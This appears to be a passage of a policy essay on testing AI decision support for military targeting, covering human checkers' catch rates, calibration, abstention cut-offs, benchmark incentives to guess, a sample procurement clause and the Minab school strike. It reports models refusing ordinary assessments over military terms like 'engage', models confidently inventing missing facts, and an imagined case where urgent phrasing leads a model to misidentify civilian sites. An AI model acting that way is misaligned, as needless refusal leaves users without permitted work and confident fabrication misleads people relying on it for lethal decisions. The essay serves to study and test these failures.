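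A stronger version would hide the model's answer for longer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same over-reliance. In targeting, a checker could first use the original records to answer narrow questions, such as who uses the building now and how old the newest image is. The software would then compare those answers with the nomination and send any conflict to a senior analyst.

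Planted errors have the best support for language-model advice, provided that checkers learn afterwards which nominations were wrong. Feedback more than halved the success of Jones's consistently wrong model, but those participants got feedback after every decision, and one planted file a week would probably teach much less. A run of planted errors could also push checkers into rejecting sound nominations. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on people working with AI, describes trust as dropping quickly after a failure and recovering slowly. The test team should therefore track false rejections as well as catches.

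A minimum review time would rule out the 20-second check, but it would not ensure that checkers read the file. A command can test whether more time helps by randomly assigning checkers to two groups and giving both the same nominations, with two minutes per nomination in one group and ten in the other. If the catch rate rises from 20% to 60%, the extra minutes are worthwhile. If it rises only to 25%, the records probably don't contain the evidence checkers need, and newer images would help more than a longer look at old ones.

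A second checker helps most when the two work separately. Suppose each catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of the sound nominations, and either can remove a nomination. If their judgments are independent, 25 of the 100 errors remain, and the error rate falls from 5.5% with one checker to about 3% with two. At ten minutes per check, the time doubles to 333 hours. If both read the same faulty file, most of the reduction in errors disappears.

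The second checker should not see the first one's verdict. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' study followed the AI more when they could see that its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, even though agreement made the AI no more likely to be right. They did not change their behaviour when the assessments conflicted. Mishra and colleagues also cite a study in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI, whether or not the AI was correct.

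More explanation from the model may not help people catch its errors. It made the Israeli participants more willing to accept AI recommendations, and in the car experiment more detail also raised acceptance without helping people find errors. Language models are a particular problem because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users mistake fluent writing and citations for signs of accuracy. A link to an intercepted call is useful if the checker opens it, but otherwise it may only make the summary look better supported.

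### Putting the catch rate into an approval test

The test needs a set of target nominations, some sound and some wrong, with independently established answers. The wrong ones should be errors the system made in earlier trials. Invented errors tend to be cruder, and checkers who catch them may still miss the plausible mistakes a language model makes.

The people who will do the job should then check these nominations with the software, records and time they will have in practice. A comparison group should judge the same buildings from the same records, but without the model's nomination or summary. If that group rejects 70% of the wrong buildings and the assisted group rejects only 40%, the model's advice is making people miss errors they would otherwise catch. If both groups reject 40%, the problem is in the files. The software should also log which documents each checker opens, and some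 of the contrary evidence should be kept outside the file, as it was at Minab, to test whether checkers look for it.

Testers should score catches and false rejections separately. To show with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 50%, checkers must catch at least 59 of 100 wrong nominations. That calculation assumes the results are independent, so the 100 nominations should be spread over many checkers, or one excellent analyst could produce a passing score alone.

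The example threshold statement applies its 1% limit to the system's own nominations. A command might instead want to apply the limit after the human check, so that good checking could make up for a less accurate model. If tests show only that the system's error rate is below 3%, and the checkers have a catch rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 5%, up to 1.6% of the approved nominations could still be wrong. The checkers would have to demonstrate a catch rate of about 69% to meet the limit. Combining two results that each hold with 95% confidence also guarantees only 90% confidence in the combined result.

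Counting the errors on the approved list directly is safer, and it also includes the mistakes that the model and the checker share. Under the rule from the earlier test, 299 independently chosen nominations that have passed the human check would all have to be correct. The system should still have to meet its own error limit, because checkers get tired and commands reassign them.

A test with many wrong nominations will probably overstate how many errors checkers catch in ordinary work. They stay suspicious when one file in ten is wrong, but research on highly accurate aids suggests they may stop looking when only one in a hundred is. At a realistic error rate of 1%, a test would need 10,000 files to include 100 errors. A practical compromise is to run a test with a higher error rate before approval, then plant a few errors in ordinary work. A unit that handles 300 nominations a month, with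 six planted errors among them, would need about 17 months to collect 100, so commands would have to pool results from several units that do the same task under the same conditions.

The approval should record how many nominations each analyst checked per shift when the catch rate was measured. The example statement allows ten, so 1,000 nominations a day would require 100 analysts on duty. A command with only 20 can limit nominations to 200 a day or ask for a new test at a faster pace. If it had each analyst check 50 without a new test, it could no longer claim the catch rate measured at ten.

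## How a model can abstain when it is unsure

A model can decline to assess a case when its chance of being right is too low, which leaves checkers fewer errors to catch. Researchers call this abstention. It requires a confidence score for each answer, and it helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Coverage is the share of cases the system still answers, and the selective error rate is the error rate among those cases alone.

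### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

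Testers measure calibration by grouping answers by similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, the model could have given each nomination one of two confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Nominations | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 680 | 97.1% | 1.9 points |
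| 90% | 300 | 220 | 73.3% | 16.7 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of cases in each band. Here it is 0.7 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 16.7, or about 6.3 percentage points. An officer who took the 90% at face value would expect one in ten of those nominations to be wrong, but more than a quarter are.

A model can be well calibrated and still have scores that are useless for abstention. A second model might assign 90% confidence to every nomination and be correct on 900 of the 1,000. Its calibration error would be zero, but its scores would not show which nominations to set aside. The model in the table is worse calibrated but far more useful for abstention, because most of its errors are in the lower band.

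*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gu and Hopkins, who propose judging confidence scores separately from accuracy. AUROC, a common way to do this, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model in the table scores about 0.78, and the one that always gives 90% as its confidence scores 0.5, the same as chance.

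### Trading coverage for accuracy

Suppose the system abstains on the 300 nominations in the lower band, of which 220 are sound and 80 are wrong. The other 700 contain 20 errors. Coverage is then 70%, and the selective error rate falls from 10% to 2.9% (20 ÷ 700). The 95% upper bound on that rate is about 4.1% by the exact binomial method.

That is still well above the 1% limit in the example threshold statement. With a finer score, a tester could try stricter cut-offs. The last two rows of this table are invented examples of what might happen.

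| Nominations kept | Coverage | Errors left | Selective error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% | 11.7% |
| 700 | 70% | 20 | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 400 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 300 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

Only the strictest cut-off would show an error rate below 1%, but it keeps just 300 of the 900 lawful targets in the sample. The example statement requires the system to find at least 70% of them. No cut-off would meet both requirements, so the system would need a better model or better files.

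The benefit also disappears if the confidence scores are unrelated to accuracy. The 300 nominations with the lowest scores would then contain about 30 errors, and the remaining 700 would contain about 70. The error rate would still be 10%, and the command would have lost about 270 sound nominations.

Abstention is least likely to prevent errors that come from false records. If a record is clear and detailed but out of date, as the one for the Minab school was, nothing in the file will lower the model's confidence score.

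A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is unsure. It refuses when it declines because of the request's subject, whether or not it could answer correctly. For example, a model asked whether an armed group uses a building abstains if it declines because the two newest records disagree about who uses it. If the file clearly shows that the group uses the building, but the model declines because the request concerns a strike, it has refused.

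Refusals can make a model look cautious without making its answers more accurate. If a model refuses 300 of the 1,000 nominations because their files mention explosives, and those nominations are no more error-prone than the rest, the error rate among the other 700 stays at 10%. The refusals in Vals AI's drone tests are therefore not evidence that those models abstain when they are likely to be wrong.

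### From Chow's reject option to selective classification

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, who studied classifiers with a "reject option". Chow's approach starts from costs. If a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs *d*, an answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The classifier should answer only if

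1 − *p* < *d*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *d*

If abstaining is a hundredth as bad as making an error, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. This follows the same reasoning as the cost-ratio rule for nominating targets.

Choosing *d* is difficult. In targeting, it changes from day to day. It is small if an analyst has time to read the file and large if nobody does. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) explains that Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener did not use explicit costs because people often cannot quantify the cost of a rejection. They instead studied how the selective error rate changes with coverage, which testers now plot as a risk–coverage curve. The rows of the table above are four points on such a curve.

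A buyer can either cap the selective error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage and have it make as few errors as possible (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, 2024). A military with an error limit should cap the error rate, because a system with coverage fixed at 70% would have to answer 70% of the files even in a week when most of them were unclear.

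*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed that abstention could work for image classifiers. The user sets an error level, and the method rejects as many images as it must to meet that level with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while classifying almost 60% of the images. The test counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses, so it was easier than a yes-or-no decision about a building.

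In SelectiveNet, the same researchers trained a single network both to classify and to abstain. Developers of language models can likewise train a model to abstain, or they can apply a cut-off to its answers afterwards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of trained models comes largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain. If a supplier reports that such training reduced errors, a buyer should therefore ask for the whole risk–coverage curve, which shows how much the improvement depends on abstention.

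### Where a confidence score comes from

A paragraph of text does not come with a confidence score, but developers have four main ways to produce one.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole sentence. But this measures how likely the wording is, not whether the claim is true. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of only 36%, even if the claim is certain. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that the probability is spread over many possible completions, such as "the group stores rockets there" and "rockets are in the building". Testers can reduce the problem by asking a yes-or-no question and reading the probability of "yes", if the supplier provides these probabilities.

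An easier method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new kinds of questions, and another in which extra training improved it. The percentage is generated text, so testers have to check it against results like any other output.

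A model's ordinary wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%, but hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Models also answered questions that lacked necessary context. Of 471 such answers, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. In targeting, an analyst could ask about "the warehouse" when the records describe two, and the model could answer about one without mentioning the other.

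Repeated answers provide another signal, because made-up details tend to change. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. In their 2026 paper, they tested this signal on four models. Each model independently answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system abstained if they were not. The published scores imply the following rates.

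| Model | Coverage without the check | Selective error rate | Coverage with the check | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check lowered every model's error rate, and Gemini's fell the most. It removed about two-thirds of Gemini's errors, along with about a seventh of its correct answers. The questions were hard, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misread a file. But many errors remained even when a model's runs agreed. The check cannot catch an error that recurs in every run. If the only record describes a school as a naval facility, ten runs will probably give the same wrong answer.

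The fourth method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Engineers collect past answers, label each one right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The activations may contain the information a probe needs. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, reflect whether a problem is solvable even when the models fail to abstain.

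A probe requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier may not give, and a set of cases with known answers. Engineers would have to train a new probe whenever the military replaced the model. A probe trained on formal Arabic might also fail on a dialect. For a military that can only send questions to a supplier's model, comparing repeated answers to the same question is probably the most practical choice, although it multiplies the computing required.

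### Choosing the cut-off on held-out cases

Conformal methods are statistical procedures that set the cut-off using held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in training. They work with any confidence score because they rely on the errors that testers observe, not on the model's own percentages. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a closely related method based on confidence bounds:

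1. Run the system on the held-out cases and record the score of each answer.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the errors among the answers it would let through.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each cut-off.
4. Choose the cut-off that lets through the most answers while its bound stays below the limit.

In the earlier table, a 1% limit would lead to the cut-off that keeps 300 nominations. If the scores are useless, the method should abstain on nearly everything, because no cut-off would reliably lower the error rate.

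Comparing many cut-offs raises the chance that one looks good by luck. To reduce this risk, a tester can choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another. If the model answers 30% of cases, the second set would need about 1,000 cases to produce the 299 correct answers that demonstrate an error rate below 1%.

The method guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence such as 95%, that the selective error rate is below the limit. This guarantee covers the average over all the cases the system answers, so a particular building may still not be a lawful target, and the error rate for a particular dialect or district may still exceed the limit.

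The guarantee also requires future cases to resemble the held-out ones. If both are random draws from the same population, errors above the cut-off should be about equally common in both. After a distribution shift, the model may be just as confident but wrong far more often, and the old cut-off would then no longer keep the error rate below the limit. An enemy could break the guarantee deliberately by planting convincing false records.

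### Why models guess

Most tests of language models reward guessing. They usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A model that guesses will therefore look better than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains, and developers choose and adjust models partly by such scores.

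Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and to state this penalty in the question. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With *t* at 50%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. It rises to 3 points at 75%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. A developer who wanted a model to answer only when at least 99% sure would therefore have to deduct as many points for one wrong answer as the model earns for 99 right ones.

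Preference training, in which developers train a model on the judgements of human raters, may make the problem worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Giving the model documents to search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

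Stating the penalty helped less than the theory might suggest. In the 2026 experiment, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points and no consistency check, all four were too confident to follow the rule well and scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations, meaning confident falsehoods, are not inevitable because models can abstain. That is true, but a model could avoid every falsehood by answering nothing, so the claim is useful only alongside a figure for coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI, which sells such models, but the mathematical point does not depend on who makes it. It is uncertain how much models would improve if developers changed their benchmarks, because the experiment changed the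 questions but not the training.

### Test results from 2025 and 2026

AbstentionBench is the broadest public test of whether models recognise questions they cannot answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false premises or answers that may have changed since the model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured how often they abstained when they should have. Abstention ranged from nearly always on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost never on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

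Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented missing information. Their intermediate steps contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. In another family of models, abstention fell after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of incentives.

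An instruction describing when to abstain improved the results without causing many unnecessary abstentions, so part of the problem is easy to fix. The scores are approximate, because a small language model graded the answers and matched human labels 88% of the time. The models tested are also old, and include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The testing company Artificial Analysis has published newer figures from a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. In late 2026, the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

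OpenAI's models have guessed far more often than Gemini models, although they are improving. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from the benchmark in October, so these rates are not directly comparable with the Gemini rates, but the gap is probably too large for that change to explain.

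These percentages are the share of questions not answered correctly that a model gets wrong, whereas a selective error rate is the share of its attempted answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and give no partial answers. A model with a hallucination rate of 51% gets about 20 of the other 40 wrong, so about a quarter of its answers are false. A model with a rate of 4% gets fewer than two wrong, or about 3% of its answers. A model that attempted nothing would have a rate of 0%, so a buyer also needs to know how many questions a model answers correctly. The rate also does not separate abstentions from refusals.

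Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led the October version of the benchmark with 54. Together with its 11% hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so roughly 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. The net score in effect sets a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model tuned to that score would be prepared for a much looser standard than a 1% limit on wrongful nominations.

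## Requiring abstention and testing for it

Public benchmarks mostly reward guessing, so a military that wants a model to abstain must explicitly require abstention and test for it. The sample clause below does both for the example system that nominates buildings from Arabic-language records. It would be used alongside the example threshold statement, and its numbers are also invented.

| Item | Requirement |
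|---|---|
| Answers | For each building, the system nominates it, reports that the evidence points to civilian use, or abstains and gives the reason. |
| Selective error limit | No more than 1% of its nominations may be errors. |
| Minimum coverage | It must answer at least 80% of the test files that independent reviewers judge current, complete and consistent. |
| Proof | Independent testers must show with 95% confidence that it meets each limit, using files the developer has never seen. |
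| Target types | Headquarters, weapons stores and communications sites each need a separate passing result. Staff may not use the system on any other type. |
| Automatic abstention | Whatever its confidence, the system abstains if the newest image is more than 30 days old, if fewer than two independent sources confirm the building's current use, or if a linked record or public map contradicts the target record. |
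| After an abstention | Nobody may nominate the building, with or without the system, until an analyst has obtained fresh evidence that resolves the reason for the abstention. The analyst enters the finding in the target database. |
| Cut-off score | Only a named officer outside the targeting unit may change it, and a new cut-off needs a new test. |
| Changes | Testers repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions or its data sources. |

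The coverage requirement applies only to files that are sound, so the system can meet it without answering unclear ones. The system must meet the requirement to pass the test, but the requirement is not a daily quota.

The ban on nominating a building after the model abstains prevents staff from adding the building by hand or asking again until the model answers. If a model abstains on a doubtful file 80% of the time, an officer who asks five times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one answer.

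Separate results make approval more expensive, since three target types would need 897 correct nominations instead of 299.

### Contract, legal review or statute

The main proposals in Congress do not require a model to abstain. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to write policy for AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including software for target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The text calls for periodic review and for testing in proportion to risk, but sets no error limit.

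The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, has the nearest wording on uncertainty. For AI that supports lethal targeting, it would require "procedures for elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents" to further human review. But if a model answers every question confidently, its users may never see any uncertainty to pass on.

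Procurement contracts are probably the quickest way to require abstention. Gillibrand's bill shows how this could work: it would add a mandatory clause to new AI contracts, and to existing ones within 90 days, requiring suppliers to report security breaches and worrying model behaviour. The Pentagon could add an abstention clause in the same way and reject any model that fails the abstention test.

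But a contract binds the supplier, not the officers who use the software. The rules on what happens after an abstention therefore belong in military orders or in the conditions of a legal review. However, governments usually keep the results of legal reviews secret, and US policy may not require a review for decision support.

A statute could bind both the supplier and the command. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that performance standards written into law can quickly become outdated and be hard to change. Congress could avoid this by requiring an error-rate limit and banning the nomination of a target after the model abstains, while letting the Pentagon set the numbers.

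The Pentagon could put those numbers in the standard framework for assessing AI models that the 2026 defence act requires it to produce by June 2027. The act calls for performance standards and testing procedures but sets no thresholds. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. According to Basumallik and colleagues, "major" means at least 500 users a year. That easily includes Maven but would leave out a specialised targeting model with 40 users.

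### Testing with paired cases

Testers can check whether a model abstains for the right reasons by giving it pairs of files. The two files in a pair describe the same building and differ in one fact. The first contains enough evidence for an answer, and in most pairs the second does not.

| What changes | First file | Second file | Correct response to the second file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image date | The image is ten days old | The same image is two years old | Abstain |
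| Agreement | Two sources report rockets in the warehouse | One reports rockets and the other reports flour | Abstain |
| Independence | Two informants each saw the rockets | Both reports repeat one intercepted call | Abstain |
| Completeness | A record names the current occupant | That record is missing | Abstain |
| Tone of the request | The officer asks for an assessment | The officer adds that aircraft are waiting | The same answer as before |

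The last row comes from an imagined case in Kwik (2025), *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. In it, officers under pressure phrase their questions urgently, and a language model that did well in testing responds by putting speed ahead of accuracy and misidentifies civilian sites as targets. Kwik points out that testers could miss this behaviour because people who know they are in a simulation may write differently. Testers should therefore copy the wording of real messages from stressful exercises.

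Testers should run a similar check on military vocabulary. Johns and colleagues found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some models' safety filters. They counted every refusal as a failure, which is reasonable because all their questions had answers. But a developer who tuned a model only to that score would have no reason to preserve its ability to abstain. If a model assesses a file written in plain language but declines the same file in military language, testers should record a refusal, not an abstention.

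Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs in which the second file should lead to an abstention.

| Response to the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answers the sound file and abstains on the flawed one | 110 |
| Answers both | 70 |
| Abstains on both | 10 |
| Abstains on the sound file and answers the flawed one | 10 |

The model abstained needlessly on 20 of the 200 files that were sound (10%) and failed to abstain on 80 of the 200 that were flawed (40%). It handled both files correctly in 55% of the pairs. A model that always abstained would never miss a flawed file, but it would fail every pair. One that abstained at random half the time would pass about a quarter of the pairs.

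The tester should also report results separately for each kind of fact that was changed, because a model might notice every old date and still treat two copies of one report as independent evidence.

Showing that a system meets the 1% limit requires a random sample of realistic files. Paired tests cannot show this because half of their files are deliberately flawed, but they are much faster to build, since changing a date or removing a record creates a new case. A command could run several hundred pairs within days of receiving a new model and reject a bad one before using scarce cases on the full test.

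U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require retesting after any significant software update or change in operating environment, but its certification rule covers only autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a Senate committee has added a provision from Kelly to its defence bill. An abstention clause would extend retesting to decision support. Kwik also argues that militaries should use each failure in the field to prevent the next, so testers could turn every wrongful nomination they discover into a new test pair.

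Testers should check the automatic rules separately. An ordinary program can compare an image's date with today's date and should block every file that is too old. Testers can then switch that program off to see whether the language model detects outdated images by itself.

### What the clause would have flagged at Minab

The clause's rules on the age and consistency of data would have had a better chance of stopping the strike on the school in Minab than a confidence cut-off alone, which probably would not have stopped it.

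The imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites, so a 30-day limit would have blocked the nomination. An image from about 2019 should already have shown the wall and the playground, so the military label was probably older than the image. A reviewer should therefore check when someone last confirmed the building's use, as well as when a satellite last photographed it.

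The age rule has to use the date of the underlying evidence, because an old record can look new if revalidation updates its date. The date of the last review would have been misleading for the school. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Hegseth in July that staff had continued to revalidate it as a military target despite an analyst's concern in 2019 (Kaine, 2026).

The agreement rule would have flagged the site if the system had searched public maps, which showed the school. The system would have found the analyst's 2019 note only if the tool that held it had been linked to the target database.

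The Pentagon's software may have issued a warning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials ignored the target-development platform's repeated built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings in a rush to provide targets, which two sources attributed to "expediency".

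If that account is right, a rule that only produces a warning has already failed, and the ban on nomination is the important part of the sample clause. The warning would also make the strike harder to defend legally, because an attacker who is warned that a record is badly out of date has a reason for doubt. Even before CNN's report, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

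CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which some staff expected Maven to flag old records. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the target-development platform but not in Maven, or if different people saw them. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

It is also unknown how many other targets carried the same warning. If only 20 of the first day's 1,000 targets did, analysts could have checked them with little delay. If 800 did, the clause would have blocked most of the opening attack, and commanders would have faced great pressure to suspend the clause.

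A fuller review might have answered some of these questions. Cohen reports that the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation, which is still unpublished, was meant to replace it.

The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that the military has added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets, alongside Maven's new features for flagging inconsistencies. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. Unless a person corrects them, a school that analysts remove from one target list could return on the next. The sample clause therefore requires the analyst to record the finding.

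### What users should see when the model abstains

When a model is unsure, the software could show its tentative answer with a warning, or hide the answer and report only that the model abstained. Experiments outside the military give some support to hiding it.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) had people judge wildlife images that an AI had passed to them because it was unsure. People judged significantly better when they knew the AI had deferred but could not see its prediction.

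Showing uncertainty can also help, depending on the wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from an AI search engine. When the AI wrote "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still relied too much on some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

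Users may also overlook signs of conflict, as people in the car-price experiment did. It therefore seems best for a targeting system to hide its tentative answer and show why it abstained, along with the original records. An analyst can check a specific reason such as "the newest image is from 2019", but might accept a guess if shown "70% likely to be a headquarters".

Hiding tentative answers also discards useful information, since many of them are right. None of these experiments involved soldiers deciding on strikes, so a command should compare both displays in its own trials.

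### Objections to mandatory abstention

Commanders under pressure may lower the cut-off or waive the rules, as officers reportedly did with Lavender's cut-off and the warnings before Minab. A lock controlled by someone outside the targeting unit would stop a hurried analyst, but probably not a senior commander who can give that person orders. A statute could require every waiver to include a name and a written reason, and to reach Congress within days. Commanders could still waive the rules, but not quietly. Kelly's bill would also let operators report concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal.

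Abstentions could also create more work than staff can handle. If a system examines 1,000 buildings a day and abstains on 300, and each takes an hour to verify, the work would fill 38 people's eight-hour shifts. But the clause does not require staff to verify every building. Unverified buildings stay off the list, so a shortage of analysts leads to fewer nominations instead of weaker checks. Staff can start with the most important sites and do much of the work before a war. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting of first-day targets would be unthinkable.

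Enemies could exploit the abstention rules by planting contradictory reports about a real headquarters. This would take little effort. Fresh imagery or a new source could often resolve the contradiction for a fixed building, but the delay might be long enough for a mobile launcher to escape. Testers should include planted contradictions and measure how long analysts take to resolve them, and auditors should look for sudden clusters of abstentions that trace back to one source. Keeping the exact cut-offs secret would also help. Some targets will still escape, but a system that never abstained would be easier to trick into nominating a clinic as a target, because the same enemy could also plant false evidence.

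Soldiers can die when a system abstains. Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter because they tend to occur in high-consequence situations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supports oversight but warns against controls that constrain AI unnecessarily and lead to missed opportunities. The sample clause reduces this risk by covering only planned lists of buildings, so troops under fire can still defend themselves on the evidence they have.

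The earlier example in which abstention held back 220 lawful targets and 80 wrong ones illustrates the trade-off for planned strikes. Even if the military lost all 220 for good, abstaining would be worthwhile as long as a wrongful strike was more than 2.75 times as bad as a missed target (220 ÷ 80). Verification would recover many of the 220, so the real break-even point is lower.

Secrecy is harder to overcome because outsiders cannot inspect target files. Even within the military, Cohen's sources said, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the details of the Minab interviews. A military could still publish its test method, the upper bound on its error rate, and the numbers of abstentions and waivers without revealing any target. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to publish standards, unclassified as far as practicable, for testing AI in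 autonomous weapons. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without inspectors who have access and staff, the public would have to trust the published figures.

Finally, a command could use a certified limit to justify more strikes. Shoker and Dorsey describe an era of "mass precision", in which militaries call individual strikes precise while the overall destruction grows. They note that more than 80% of Gaza's buildings were damaged or destroyed. A command could keep its certificate while nominating ten times as many buildings, so the clause needs the threshold statement's cap on total errors. The certificate should also specify that it covers only the identification of buildings, because a correctly identified headquarters may still have a family living upstairs.
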